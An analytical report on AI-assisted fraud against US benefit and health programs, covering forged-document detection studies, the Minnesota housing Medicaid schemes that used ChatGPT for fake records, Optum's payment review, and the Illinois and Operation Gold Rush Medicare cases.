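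The reviewers made 132 judgments and passed the file as clear in 115 of them. They cited a problem caused by the forgery in only 14 judgments (10.6 percent), and each time it was a mismatched number, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement. They noticed the mismatch in 9 of 23 files where it was within a single document, but in only 5 of 78 where they had to compare documents. They found nothing in the 31 files that had no mismatch.

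Some reviewers complained about how the documents looked, but the features they objected to were also in the genuine originals. Three other suspicions were about genuine details, including a real transfer and an account that was in fact empty. In a benefits office, suspicions like these could delay honest people's claims.

This was a small study by employees of a detection company. It included no untouched documents, so its results can't be used to estimate a false positive rate. The forgers also left in mismatches they knew about. More careful forgers would have removed the only clues that worked, although reviewers might then have found others or contacted the bank.

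In another experiment, people correctly identified fakes among documents altered by GPT-Image-2 50.1 percent of the time, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*. In November 2025, however, ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, quoted a practitioner who had "yet to see an AI‑generated receipt that would genuinely fool me". This is limited reassurance, because people don't usually know about the forgeries they have missed.

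The same difficulty affects a much-cited poll of UK housing staff. Sibthorpe, a director at the consultancy Crowe, polled the audience at a session for housing fraud investigators. Forty-five percent suspected they had encountered AI-generated documents at work, 15 percent had confirmed it, 26 percent reported no exposure and 13 percent were unsure. These figures add up to 99 percent, so the 15 percent were probably a separate group from the 45 percent.

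Denyer and Sibthorpe think the gap between suspicion and confirmation means that many fakes go undetected, but some of the suspicions may also have been wrong. They don't say how many people answered, and a fraud session attracts people who already worry about fraud. Crowe also sells counter-fraud services. The poll is reasonable evidence that investigators find AI forgeries hard to confirm, but it doesn't reliably show how common the forgeries are.

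Forgeries are more likely to be detected when someone can compare them with other records. In August 2026, a US contract appeals board found that a contractor may have used AI to falsify financial documents in a payment dispute (Robles, 2026, *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents*). The case did not involve a benefit claim, and the finding is far from proof that the contractor used AI.

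Inconsistencies are relatively easy to find in a payment dispute because each side has a reason to read the other's papers closely, and the government can compare an invoice or a statement of costs with its own contract and payment records. If the dates or amounts conflict, the contractor has to explain why, without anyone having to decide whether the document looks real. A caseworker checking a payslip from an unfamiliar employer has no such records to hand and usually has much less time.

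### Asking the source

Source verification means asking whoever holds the original record, so a caseworker can compare a payslip with that record however good the forgery is. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, the invented applicants had no accounts at the banks named on their statements, so asking the banks to confirm the account holders' names would probably have exposed even a flawless forgery. Ren and colleagues did not test this, but they recommend independent confirmation when a decision depends on a document's origin.

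Staff should check a document using contact details from an official register or a connection the agency has already set up, not the details on the document itself. In one of El Jakani and colleagues' forgeries, the verification code on the certificate pointed to a different website. A phone number on a forged payslip could likewise lead to an accomplice.

None of these studies measured the cost of source verification, which varies a lot by source. Connecting to a large database requires legal agreements and technical work, but each check is then cheap and, as the pandemic test of Social Security numbers showed, quick. Contacting small employers one by one takes staff time on every claim and delays payment. Reading documents appears cheaper. Ren's reviewers received $25 or $30 per set of 42 to 47 files, roughly 50 to 70 cents per file, but they missed most of the forgeries.

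| Source | Cost | Who it leaves out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer, by phone or email | Staff time on every claim | Self-employed people, and workers whose employer has closed or doesn't reply | The employer is part of the fraud |
| Wage or tax records | Low per check, once the agency has legal access | People paid in cash, and those whose latest pay isn't recorded yet | The employer has reported false wages |
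| Bank | Low per check, once connected | People without a bank account | A thief controls an account in the victim's name |
| Clinic or online medical service | Staff time, or very little if the issuer has a verification page | Patients whose clinic has closed or keeps only paper files | The clinic has issued a false certificate |

Federal agencies blamed far more of their fiscal 2022 improper payments on not checking information they could access than on missing records.

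A colluding employer is harder to catch, because it will confirm a job that never existed. Wage reports filed before the claim are better evidence than a phone call, since to fake them the employer would have had to plan the fraud in advance and would normally owe tax on the reported wages. The agency can also look for an unusual number of claims from one small firm. False certificates from real clinics cause the same problem. El Jakani and colleagues note that their software cannot detect a false statement from the issuer's own system, and calling the issuer would not expose it either.

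People with no digital record still need a way to prove their case. A cleaner paid in cash may have only a handwritten note from a client, and a refugee's employment records may be in a country whose government doesn't answer requests. An agency that treats a missing record as proof of a false claim will wrongly reject some of these people. Agencies can instead interview them, ask for several independent pieces of evidence, or make a small first payment while they check. Document detectors can help staff decide which of these claims to examine first, but they make too many errors to justify refusing a claim on a detector's result alone.

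## Minnesota's housing program: service records written with ChatGPT

Six men have admitted stealing about $5.7 million from a Minnesota housing program and using ChatGPT to fake records of their work. Their guilty pleas are much stronger evidence of AI use than statements by agencies and vendors. The men billed Medicaid first and made the records later, when insurers asked for proof, so they did not get the money by using ChatGPT. Minnesota now checks for suspicious billing before it pays, but only in claims that the state pays directly, so the new review would not cover a similar scheme that billed insurers.

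### A program with few barriers

Housing Stabilization Services helped people with disabilities, including older people and people with mental illnesses or addictions, find and keep housing. In July 2020 Minnesota became the first state to cover this help through Medicaid. Companies enrolled as providers and billed for their services. According to the IRS's *Six additional defendants charged, one defendant pleads guilty in ongoing fraud schemes* (2025), the program was easy to defraud because it had low barriers to entry and required few records. One company registered with the state and applied to join the program in the same month.

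The state had predicted that the program would cost about $2.6 million a year. It paid out more than $21 million in 2021, $42 million in 2022, $74 million in 2023 and $104 million in 2024, 40 times the forecast. Growth on this scale was a reason to look harder at who was billing, even though some of it may have reflected real need and the forecast may have been poor. Officials could see the growth without opening any client's file.

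The state closed the program in 2025, and the legislature repealed it the following year, according to the *Corrective Action Plan (CAP) Timeline* (2026) from the Minnesota Department of Human Services (DHS), which runs Medicaid in the state. Closing the program stopped the fraud but also ended the service for people who needed it.

### The two schemes

Anthony Jefferson and Lester Brown lived in Philadelphia and had no ties to Minnesota, but they registered companies there and enrolled as providers after hearing that the program was a good way to make money. On repeated trips to Minneapolis, they recruited clients at homeless shelters and subsidized housing, calling themselves "The Housing Guys". Between February 2022 and June 2025, they took about $3.5 million for some 230 clients, or roughly $15,000 each, according to the IRS's *Fraud tourists plead guilty to Minneapolis Medicaid fraud*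 (2026).

Jefferson had employees write false client notes and signed some of them with the names of workers who did not exist. Brown mostly kept no notes, although the program required them. When insurers asked for documentation, the two men made up emails about their clients and used ChatGPT to write client notes. Both admitted in court to using ChatGPT, according to FOX 9's *'Fraud tourists' plead guilty to Minnesota Medicaid scheme*.

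In the other scheme, four men from the Minneapolis–St. Paul area ran a company called Brilliant Minds Services from an office building in St. Paul. They signed up about 350 people and submitted thousands of claims that were inflated or for services they never provided. They took about $2.2 million, or roughly $6,300 per client, and used ChatGPT to fabricate records when asked to support their claims, according to the Department of Justice's *Four Men Plead Guilty to $2M Minnesota Medicaid Fraud*.

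| | Philadelphia pair | Four Minnesota men |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme began | February 2022 | April 2022 |
| Scheme ended | June 2025 | April 2025 |
| Guilty pleas | February 9, 2026 | July 7 to 23, 2026 |
| Time from start to plea | 4 years | 4 years and 3 months |

The two Philadelphia men billed for more than three years before the state suspended their payments in summer 2025 and referred them to law enforcement. Prosecutors announced charges that December, and the men pleaded guilty less than two months later.

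Each of the six pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud, which carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. Jefferson's plea deal sets a range of 5 to 6½ years and Brown's a range of 3½ to 4½, but a judge will decide the sentences. Neither man appears to have been sentenced by early December 2026. The court had set no sentencing dates for the other four by late July. There is no public figure yet for how much of the $5.7 million the government will recover, because judges normally order restitution at sentencing and prosecutors mentioned no seized or repaid money when they announced the pleas.

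### Why asking for notes is a weak check

To get paid, the men needed real Medicaid clients and plausible claims for services. They needed notes only if someone asked for them later, so ChatGPT helped them hide the fraud after they had been paid.

Fraudsters could also fake service records without AI. Jefferson's employees wrote false notes for him, and prosecutors allege that another housing provider, Pristine Health, worked with a company whose business was generating fake program paperwork. ChatGPT offered a cheaper way to produce such records. It may also have helped the schemes last longer, because a provider with no notes would obviously arouse suspicion. It is hard to tell how much difference the fake notes made, because the plea announcements do not indicate whether they satisfied the insurers.

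When an insurer asks a provider for notes, the evidence comes from the party under suspicion. An employer or a tax office can confirm a pay stub, but often only the provider and the client know whether a housing consultation took place. The provider also learns from the request which claims are in doubt, so a dishonest one can write notes to fit them.

Trying to detect AI-written notes would not solve this problem, because detection tools make many mistakes and an honest provider might use a chatbot to write up a real visit. Minnesota's Medicaid fraud prosecutors have recently seen progress notes from mental health providers that appear to be AI-made, according to Government Technology's *Minnesota Uses Artificial Intelligence to Fight AI Fraud*. Such notes are a reason to check whether the visits took place, but they do not show that the visits were made up.

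Notes aren't good evidence that anyone received a service, but asking for them still has some value. It can catch a careless provider who failed to invent any, and a fabricated record can later help prosecutors prove that false billing was deliberate.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the notes

Billing data can expose a false claim even when the notes are convincing. One housing provider charged in December 2025 allegedly billed for the same employee helping several clients during the same one- or two-hour blocks. The owner also claimed to have personally provided more than 3,600 billable hours in 2024, or nearly ten hours a day, every day of the year. A more careful fraudster could avoid this check by billing for believable hours.

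Clients and their families can say whether anyone came. In a related program that provides daily help at home, a company billed for 12 hours of care a day for a man with severe mental illness. According to the IRS, his mother, who visited at least once a week, said the company provided far less care than that. But clients recruited at a shelter may be hard to find again, and some people have a reason to go along with the fraud. In an autism therapy case, prosecutors say the provider paid parents every month to enroll their children.

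Site visits can show whether a company exists and whether its listed staff work there. More than 40 times in about a year, state investigators looked into providers in the St. Paul building that housed Brilliant Minds. But an empty office is weak evidence against a housing provider, because staff usually work in clients' homes or elsewhere in the community.

In 2026 the legislature voted to extend electronic visit verification to most of the services the state considers high-risk. This system uses GPS software to record where and when a service takes place, who provides it and who receives it. A provider cannot use a chatbot to create that record months later. The system can show that a worker's device was in the right place, but not whether the worker did anything useful there.

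### The National Fraud Enforcement Division

The Justice Department created its National Fraud Enforcement Division in April 2026. It took over the Criminal Division's tax section, health care fraud unit, and unit for market, government and consumer fraud, according to Ropes & Gray's *DOJ's New National Fraud Enforcement Division Signals Where It Will Focus* (2026). Colin McDonald, who also spoke for the department about the ghost student cases, heads the division. In *The Fraud Division's Enforcement Priorities* (2026), he described its mission as prosecuting fraud "no matter its size or complexity".

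The division has about 500 attorneys and staff, according to Latham & Watkins' *DOJ’s National Fraud Enforcement Division Announces Sweeping Enforcement Priorities* (2026), but many of them already worked on fraud elsewhere in the department. Bureaucracy Times, a small news site, puts the number of transferred prosecutors at more than 150 in *The Fraud Division Arrived Before Its Budget Did* (2026), which draws on law firms' accounts. The department had told Congress in January that it would staff and fund the division from existing resources.

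The department has reportedly asked for $30 million and 140 positions for the division in fiscal 2027. In September the House voted 352 to 72 for a bill that would establish the division in law, but the bill includes no money and was still in the Senate in early December.

The division also runs the National Fraud Detection Center, which opened on August 24. It brings together the FBI, the Treasury, PRAC, twelve inspector general offices and other investigators to find people who defraud several programs at once, according to the Department of Justice (2026). Working together could help because an investigator in one program may not know that a suspect is also billing another. The center had published no results by early December, according to Bureaucracy Times.

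Better leads could shorten the years a scheme runs before anyone notices, but prosecution mostly comes after the money is gone. It also takes a lot of people. Five federal agencies investigated the Philadelphia pair, and three investigated the other four men. The Justice Department did not say what either investigation cost.

### Minnesota's review before payment

Governor Tim Walz announced on October 29, 2025, that Minnesota would review claims for 14 high-risk services before payment. The state hired Optum, a subsidiary of the insurance company UnitedHealth Group, to do the reviews. The services included the housing program, autism therapy, rides to medical appointments, adult day care and help for people living at home.

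DHS sends Optum the claims data, and Optum takes about five days to analyze the claims and tell the state which ones look wrong. DHS staff then take about five more days to examine each flagged claim and either release it or look into it further. They may ask for case notes, contact the provider or client, or refer the case to the department's inspector general. DHS, not Optum, makes the decision, according to Connolly (2026), in *House Human Services Committee Hearing*, a presentation by the department's deputy commissioner.

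The state normally has 30 days to pay or deny a simple claim and 90 days for a complex one, according to the Minnesota Department of Human Services. Some suspect claims can wait up to 90 days.

Optum used an AI tool to help turn the state's written billing rules into database searches, which its analysts checked with state officials. By January 2026 it had run 192 of these searches, which look for patterns such as a provider claiming to meet dozens of clients in a day or billing repeatedly for the same hours. DHS originally said that Optum would verify that services were "necessary, correctly documented and provided". Billing data cannot establish all of that, so the state still has to contact people or find other evidence.

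The review has an advantage over the insurers' requests because the state can ask questions before it pays. Contacting the client before releasing a flagged claim is a better check than reading only the provider's notes, which are the kind of evidence that the six men fabricated.

### What Optum's figures count

Optum also searched past claims for the same 14 services. Optum's *Minnesota Payment Integrity* (2026) describes the data as covering 46 months, although the dates it gives, October 2022 to December 2025, cover only 39. The findings include several very different amounts:

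| Amount | What it counts | Why it is not a fraud total |
|---|---|---|
| $52.3 million | Past payments that clearly broke billing policy | Can include honest mistakes |
| More than $1.7 billion | Past payments that clearer or stricter policies might have stopped | Many may have been allowed at the time |
| More than $165 million | A fall in inappropriate billing from the third to the fourth quarter of 2025 | Estimates money not spent, and the fall could have several causes |
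| More than $21 million | Past claims by particular providers that Optum sent to the state for review | The state had yet to decide what was wrong |
| More than $2.9 million | Claims flagged before payment in December and January | A flag is only a reason to look further |

Optum's $1.7 billion figure covers claims that the state would probably have denied or adjusted if its policies had been more precise. It could therefore include claims from providers who honestly followed a vague rule. Some of these claims also can't be judged without a review of medical records.

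The claims examined are usually said to total $9.4 billion, though Optum's summary does not give that figure. If it is right, claims that clearly broke policy made up about 0.6 percent of the total, and potentially vulnerable claims about 18 percent. Neither percentage is a fraud rate, and fraud could exceed both, because an invented visit with a real client at a believable time may break no rule that shows up in billing data.

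The $165 million is weak evidence that the new review saved money. Optum did not deliver its first analysis of unpaid claims until December 31, at the end of the fourth quarter. During that quarter, the state also removed about 800 inactive providers and stopped accepting new ones in high-risk services. Fear of investigation may also have reduced false billing, but Optum's summary does not separate these effects.

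The totals were provisional. In February Connolly told legislators that DHS was still validating the findings and refining the analysis. The department's public updates through early November do not revise either the $52.3 million or the $1.7 billion figure. In July it reported identifying more than $56 million for recovery since 2020, but that figure comes from 3,594 investigations over a longer period and does not update Optum's. It is also the amount the state wants back, not the amount it has received.

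### Results and delays

The live review's early results were small compared with the headline figures. Optum flagged about $231,000 in unpaid claims in December 2025 and $2.67 million in January 2026, after doubling the number of tests from 14 to 28. Autism therapy accounted for 83 percent of the January total. About $2.47 million of that total was on hold when Optum reported it, and the other $207,000 was due to be paid. Optum did not report how much the state eventually refused to pay.

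DHS's updates through early November also do not give the amount of money the review has stopped or the number of flagged claims that were genuine. The department does report how many providers it has stopped paying. It stopped payments to 540 in 2025, and the total since January 2025 had reached 636 by late May 2026. In November it said it had stopped payments to about 600 in the previous ten months. If all three figures are right, it stopped paying roughly 500 providers between June and October. These actions can follow tips, audits and investigations, so they do not measure the success of Optum's review.

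Even providers that Optum does not flag now wait longer for their money, and flagged claims can take longer still. DHS used to pay every two weeks for claims from the previous two weeks. It now pays for claims from the two weeks before that. Connolly called this a one-time delay. Payments shift only once, but providers have to finance the gap for as long as the new schedule lasts. A company that bills $20,000 every two weeks needs another $20,000 to cover wages and rent, which a small provider may not have.

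A separate check caused much more disruption. Between January and May 2026, under federal pressure, Minnesota reviewed the enrollment of nearly 5,600 providers of high-risk services. Providers had to submit paperwork, complete background checks and pass unannounced site visits. The state sent disenrollment notices to 3,411 of them, about 61 percent, but referred only 59 of those to its inspector general. Thousands of cases were still unresolved in July, according to *MN Medicaid providers in limbo after rapid revalidation process* (Hoggard, 2026).

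By October 30, 3,896 providers had passed, 852 were still appealing, and 709 had been removed and could no longer appeal. Most of the original notices resulted from missing paperwork or failed site visits, and even a misspelled name could prevent verification. The high initial failure rate is better evidence that the process was hard to complete than that fraud was widespread. According to the Minnesota Department of Human Services, however, federal officials presented the results as evidence of widespread fraud.

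### Claims that insurers pay

Optum's review covers only fee-for-service claims, which the state pays directly. For many other Medicaid members, the state pays an insurer, and the insurer pays the provider. Optum left those claims out of its study of past payments too.

Insurers questioned the records in the Philadelphia case and, according to the Department of Justice, in the Brilliant Minds case, so at least some of the false claims probably went through insurers. The state's new review would not have examined those claims.

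The size of the gap is unclear. *CMS Quietly Releases Medicaid State Improper Payment Rates for 2025*, an article from the health policy center Georgetown CCF, suggests many, if not all, of the 14 services were probably fee-for-service. The housing cases are evidence that not all were, and prosecutors say one autism provider took money from both DHS and the insurer UCare. In March 2026 the state was planning more oversight of insurers, but in July DHS still described the Optum review as covering fee-for-service claims.

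### The dispute over $9 billion

Federal prosecutors have estimated that fraud in the 14 services could exceed $9 billion over seven years. Walz called the estimate speculation. The $9.4 billion usually given for the claims Optum examined is a separate figure that includes legitimate payments.

There is reason to suspect large losses. The housing program cost far more than expected, and spending on the related program for daily help at home rose from about $4.6 million in 2021 to more than $170 million in 2024. Prosecutors can also see bank records and investigative files that the public cannot. But rapid growth does not show what share of the money was stolen, and DHS says the facts do not support the claim that half of all Medicaid payments for some services are fraudulent.

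DHS counted about $25.65 million in alleged Medicaid fraud in the cases that federal prosecutors described in December 2025, only 0.3 percent of the $9 billion estimate. That count is too low to serve as an estimate of all fraud, because cases take years to build and prosecutors have since charged more people.

Minnesota's defenders also cite its low rate of improper Medicaid payments, 2.2 percent in the 2025 federal figures compared with 6.12 percent nationally. Georgetown CCF argues that this rate undermines federal claims that the state lacks basic controls. The low rate is reasonable evidence that Minnesota usually follows payment rules, but the federal Medicaid agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), says that such rates do not measure fraud.

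The dispute has affected Minnesota's Medicaid funding. CMS paused $549.7 million between February and July 2026, and the state has contested $519.2 million of that, according to KFF's *Pauses in Federal Medicaid Funding for Minnesota* (2026). In November the federal government was withholding nearly $113 million, and local officials and providers did not know how it had calculated that amount, according to CBS News' *Feds withhold $113M in Medicaid funds to Minnesota* (2026).

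CMS says its analysis, which uses AI, has identified 870 Minnesota providers at high risk of fraud or unusual billing. In October, DHS said CMS had refused to share its methods or the underlying evidence. Without that evidence, the state cannot tell which of the 870 to stop paying.

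## Two Medicare schemes: payments held and payments made

In June 2025 US authorities announced charges over two large schemes against Medicare, the federal health program for people aged 65 and over and for some disabled people. In an Illinois case, the defendants allegedly used AI to fake recordings of patients agreeing to receive medical products, and Medicare and its private plans paid $418.6 million. In the other scheme, called Operation Gold Rush, investigators noticed strange billing early and Medicare held most of the payments, paying about $41 million of the $4.45 billion it was due to pay. The hold did not cover the private insurers that top up Medicare's payments, and they paid about $900 million. The main Gold Rush indictment does not mention AI.

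### What the recordings were for

From April 2022 to May 2023, Medicare covered up to eight home COVID-19 tests a month for each patient. Suppliers were supposed to send tests only to patients who asked for them and to keep proof of each request, such as a recorded phone call in which the patient says yes.

In the Illinois indictment, the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Ruknuddin “Rick” Charolia* (2025), prosecutors allege that two of the five defendants ran a call center in Pakistan that collected patients' Medicare numbers through hacking and deceptive advertising. They allegedly sold the numbers to US laboratories and medical suppliers, along with fabricated records and recordings, some made with AI. The laboratories and suppliers then billed for COVID-19 tests, braces and genetic tests that patients had not requested, did not need or never received. The defendants owned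 some of these companies and had recruited other people to pose as the owners.

The false claims came to at least $703.8 million. Medicare and Medicare Advantage plans (private plans that the government pays to cover Medicare patients) paid a total of $418.6 million. The government has seized about $44.7 million from bank accounts, according to CMS's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (2025).

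Prosecutors have not said how much of the $418.6 million was for COVID-19 tests or how many of the recordings were AI-made, so the figure is not an estimate of losses to AI. The patients' consent to the tests was "sometimes even faked" with AI, according to the Justice Department's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in Charges Against 324 Individuals*, so other recordings may have been faked by other means or may have been of real calls. AI probably made the recordings cheaper, but the fraud could have gone ahead without it, because a call center has plenty of staff who could play a patient.

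### Checks that do not need a recording

Suppliers had to keep proof of consent on file, so it mattered mainly if an auditor later asked for it. Like the Minnesota providers' ChatGPT notes, this proof came from the business under suspicion. A recording may be even harder to judge than a written note, because an auditor rarely has a sample of the patient's real voice to compare it with.

Medicare could instead ask the patient, using contact details from its own files. It could also ask for delivery records, or for invoices showing that the laboratory had bought as many tests as it billed for. An invoice can be forged too, but the manufacturer can confirm whether the sale took place.

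These checks would be impractical for every claim. Two of the laboratory claims in the indictment were for $120 each, and the laboratories received $94.08 for each. Contacting a patient about every such claim would use up much of the saving. But when a laboratory's billing suddenly rose, Medicare could contact a few dozen of its patients. If most of them had never asked for tests, Medicare could stop paying that laboratory.

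It would have to ask soon after the claim. One laboratory billed in April 2023 for something it had supposedly provided the previous September, and many patients would struggle to remember a phone call from seven months earlier. Medicare also gave suppliers a year after the program ended to bill for tests they had already provided.

### A similar case in 2026

Prosecutors made a similar allegation about AI in the national health care fraud takedown of June 2026. Amirali Bhimani of Naperville, Illinois, allegedly sold patients' details to laboratories and helped provide fake recordings of patients agreeing to receive COVID-19 tests. The person who supplied the recordings allegedly told Bhimani that they were AI-generated. In less than six months, the laboratories billed Medicare about $342 million and received about $240 million, according to the Justice Department's *United States Attorney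 Andrew S. Boutros Announces Charges Against Two Chicago-Area Defendants* (2026).

At $94 per claim, $240 million would be about 2.5 million claims. Staff could not have listened to that many recordings, however good they were at recognizing fakes.

Medicare paid about 70 percent of the amount billed in the Bhimani case and 60 percent in another Justice Department case involving $227 million in false laboratory claims. The Illinois figure is similar, at 59 percent. The Bhimani and Charolia cases may overlap, since both involve selling patients' details and fake consent recordings to laboratories, so adding their losses together could count some of the money twice.

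### How Gold Rush got into Medicare

The Gold Rush group, based in Russia and elsewhere, bought more than 30 companies that Medicare had already approved, so it did not have to apply as a new supplier. It paid foreign nationals and others to pose as the owners. It then billed Medicare for urinary catheters, glucose monitors and other equipment in the names of more than a million real patients, and sent them almost nothing. It also used the identities of more than 7,000 doctors, according to Diamond and Weber in *Inside Operation Gold Rush, largest health care fraud bust in U.S. history*.

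One of the companies was Priority 1 Medical Equipment in Bowling Green, Kentucky, which the group bought for $200,000 in March 2024. It billed Medicare about $667 million for some 50,000 patients. Investigators who went to its office found empty shelves.

When a supplier changes hands, the new owner has to apply to Medicare again and be approved before receiving any payments. In the main Gold Rush indictment, the Justice Department's *United States of America against Imam Nakhmatullaev* (2025), prosecutors allege that the group skipped this step. But it registered the new owners with state governments, which was necessary to open bank accounts, and used the same agent for each filing. Medicare could have found the unreported sales by comparing its list of suppliers with the states' company records. A mismatch would not prove fraud, because an honest buyer might also forget to tell Medicare,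 but it would be a good reason to delay payment until someone had visited the office.

### How the hold worked

The surge in claims began in late 2022, and the investigation started early the next year. Data analysts at the Justice Department and its partners detected the unusual billing. The companies eventually billed for more than a billion catheters, and an official in the health department's Office of Inspector General doubted that the United States could make that many in that time.

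Patients noticed too. Medicare sends them statements of what suppliers have billed in their names, and Medicare and its contractors received more than 400,000 complaints about the group's companies. These statements let patients report a false claim even if the supplier has invented records to support it. But someone has to act on the complaints. When Gerald Quindry, a retired engineer, reported a $15,500 bill for catheters that no doctor had ordered, Medicare's representatives seemed unsure what to do about it.

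CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, responded by suspending payments to the suspect companies. A suspension applies to the supplier as a whole, so staff do not have to prove that each claim is false. Medicare still processes the claims but sets the money aside in escrow while investigators work. Of the $4.45 billion Medicare was due to pay, about $4.41 billion, or 99 percent, went into escrow.

According to Medical Economics' *455 defendants charged in massive $6.5 billion health care fraud takedown* (2026), CMS can act quickly because it needs only a "credible allegation of fraud", and the supplier has limited opportunity to object before an appeal. That is a much lower standard than a conviction requires. It is appropriate for a company with no stock, but an honest supplier suspended by mistake would still have to pay its staff and rent. CMS suspended 1,079 providers in connection with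 the 2026 takedown, and the Justice Department did not say how many it expected to charge or clear.

The government also has to take legal steps to return held money to Medicare's trust fund. In June 2025, CMS and its parent department said they intended to seek the return of the $4.41 billion. A year later, the department's inspector general had brought 25 actions seeking more than $10 billion in suspended payments from various providers.

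### How supplemental payments escaped the hold

Medicare pays 80 percent of the cost of covered medical equipment. Many patients buy supplemental insurance from private companies to pay the remaining 20 percent. These insurers rely on Medicare to process claims. Their contracts required them to pay their share of any processed claim, even if Medicare then suspended its own payment. Quindry's insurer, for example, paid 20 percent of the $15,500 bill, or about $3,100.

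Prosecutors allege that the group took advantage of this by continuing to bill Medicare after CMS began suspending its companies, so that it could collect from the supplemental insurers. The insurers usually mailed paper checks, so the group hired office staff to collect and deposit them. When a bank became suspicious and restricted the accounts, the group opened new ones elsewhere. The insurers eventually stopped paying as well, and the group moved on to new companies.

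If $4.45 billion was Medicare's 80 percent, the other 20 percent would have been about $1.1 billion. The insurers paid $900 million, about four-fifths of that, and some patients presumably had no supplemental insurance, so Medicare's hold seems to have done little to protect the insurers. Contracts that let them hold their share whenever Medicare suspended a supplier would have protected them better.

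The supplemental payments also make it harder to judge how much the hold saved. The group kept sending claims after it knew that Medicare had stopped paying some of its companies, because each claim could still bring a check from an insurer. It might have sent fewer if it had been unable to collect anything. Even without a formal suspension, Medicare would probably have noticed the problem before paying the full $4.45 billion. The $4.41 billion in escrow, which the group did not get, is therefore an upper limit on what the hold saved.

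### Comparing the two schemes

| | Illinois case | Operation Gold Rush |
|---|---|---|
| Billed | $703.8 million | $10.6 billion |
| Paid by Medicare | $418.6 million, including Medicare Advantage plans | About $41 million |
| Paid by supplemental insurers | None reported | About $900 million |
| Held before payment | None reported | About $4.41 billion |
| Seized | $44.7 million | $27.7 million |
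| Seized, as a share of money paid | 11% | 3% |

The amounts billed are a poor measure of what either scheme could have taken, because Medicare pays its own prices rather than the supplier's. In the Illinois case, one supplier billed $8,150 for equipment and received $2,565.66. The government's figures for the whole 2025 takedown show a similar gap, with $14.6 billion in intended losses and $2.9 billion in actual losses (Fortune, 2025).

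Medicare kept nearly all of its money in Gold Rush but lost most of what laboratories and suppliers billed in the Illinois case. Holding payments in escrow must explain some of this difference, since fraudsters cannot move that money abroad. In Gold Rush, Medicare held about 160 times as much as investigators had seized by June 2025.

But the schemes differed in too many other ways to show how much an earlier hold would have saved in Illinois. Gold Rush was 15 times as large, and a billion catheters are much easier to notice than laboratory claims for $120 each. Patients are also more likely to complain about a $15,500 bill. The free COVID-19 tests came from a program designed to send out large numbers quickly, so a sudden rise in billing would have looked less suspicious. And some of the Illinois claims went to private Medicare Advantage plans, each of which investigates fraud itself and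 may see only part of a scheme. Comparing similar suppliers that CMS suspended at different times would provide better evidence.

In Gold Rush, Medicare and the supplemental insurers together paid about $941 million, more than twice the amount paid in the Illinois case. The hold protected taxpayers, but many of the same older people pay premiums to the supplemental insurers, which may pass the loss on to them.

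### Pleas, arrests and fugitives

Most of this account rests on allegations. In the Illinois case, four of the five defendants are fugitives who may be in Pakistan or the United Arab Emirates, according to The Jerusalem Post. The health department's inspector general still lists one of them, Charolia, as wanted (HHS-OIG, *Ruknuddin “Rick” Charolia*). No court has yet tested the claim that the defendants used AI. That claim is more specific than the warnings from agencies and vendors, because a grand jury approved the charges, but it is weaker than the Minnesota men's admissions.

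Prosecutors have made more progress in Gold Rush. In early February 2026 Renat Abramov, who had worked at a bank branch in Brooklyn, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money. He opened accounts for people posing as company owners and helped launder more than $8 million, according to the Justice Department's *Brooklyn Banker Pleads Guilty to Laundering Proceeds of Medicare Fraud*. The plea is good evidence of how the money moved, but the amount he helped launder is less than 1 percent of the $941 million.

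When the authorities announced the operation, they had charged nineteen people and arrested twelve of them. But of the eleven defendants in the main indictment, police in Estonia had arrested four and the other seven were at large, according to the IRS's *Eleven defendants indicted in multibillion health care fraud scheme* (2025). By June 2026 Estonia had sent two defendants to the United States.

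A later indictment accuses Erekle Gugava, a Georgian national, of laundering money for the group. Gugava allegedly owned a Pennsylvania supplier that billed Medicare and private insurers at least $1.3 billion between February and July 2025, according to *Man charged in $1.3B DME fraud scheme* from Becker's ASC. If the allegations are true, the group was still using the same method more than two years after investigators first noticed it. A hold can limit what each company collects, but it does not stop the group from buying another one.

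### What enforcement returns

Federal agencies report large returns on what they spend fighting health care fraud, but the figures measure different things:

| Program | Reported return per dollar, fiscal 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare program integrity (CMS) | $22.30 | Estimated savings, 68% of them from avoiding payments |
| Health department's inspector general | $12.70 | Expected recoveries and money owed |
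| State Medicaid fraud units | $4.64 | Recoveries from criminal and civil cases |

CMS reported $41.9 billion in Medicare savings for the year, which at that rate of return implies spending of about $1.9 billion. The year before, it reported savings of $26.3 billion and a return of $14.60 per dollar spent, which implies spending of about $1.8 billion. Spending therefore hardly changed, and the return rose almost entirely because estimated savings grew by 59 percent.

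About two-thirds of those savings came from what CMS calls cost avoidance, such as automatically denying claims or removing a supplier from Medicare. Without those avoided payments, the return would be about $7 per dollar. They should count, since the purpose of a hold is to stop money before it leaves. But CMS has to estimate what it would otherwise have paid, and that estimate can be very uncertain when fraudsters keep billing a program that has stopped paying them, as they did in Gold Rush.

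The inspector general's $12.70 figure comes from HHS-OIG's *Saving Taxpayer Dollars in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It counts "expected recoveries and receivables", according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Federal healthcare watchdog reports $5.6B in recoveries, savings*, so some of the money has not yet arrived and some may never arrive. Some of the biggest settlements also come from large companies such as Walgreens, which agreed to pay $350 million over allegations about unlawful prescriptions. Unlike a pharmacy chain, a fugitive with money in several countries has no obvious assets to seize and little reason to cooperate. The average return is therefore a poor guide to what the government can expect from pursuing a group like the one in Gold Rush.

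The state units' figure is closest to the ordinary meaning of recovery. HHS-OIG's *Medicaid Fraud Control Units Annual Report* puts their recoveries at almost $2 billion and implies that they spent about $430 million. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers, points out that some of the recovered money came from investigations that began in earlier years, so a single year's ratio compares one year's costs with the results of several years' work.

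Seizures more directly measure what investigators recover from organized fraud. In the 2025 takedown, the government seized more than $245 million, about 8 percent of the actual losses. States recovered a much smaller share of estimated pandemic unemployment fraud, roughly 1 percent, but the takedown figure covers only schemes that prosecutors have charged.

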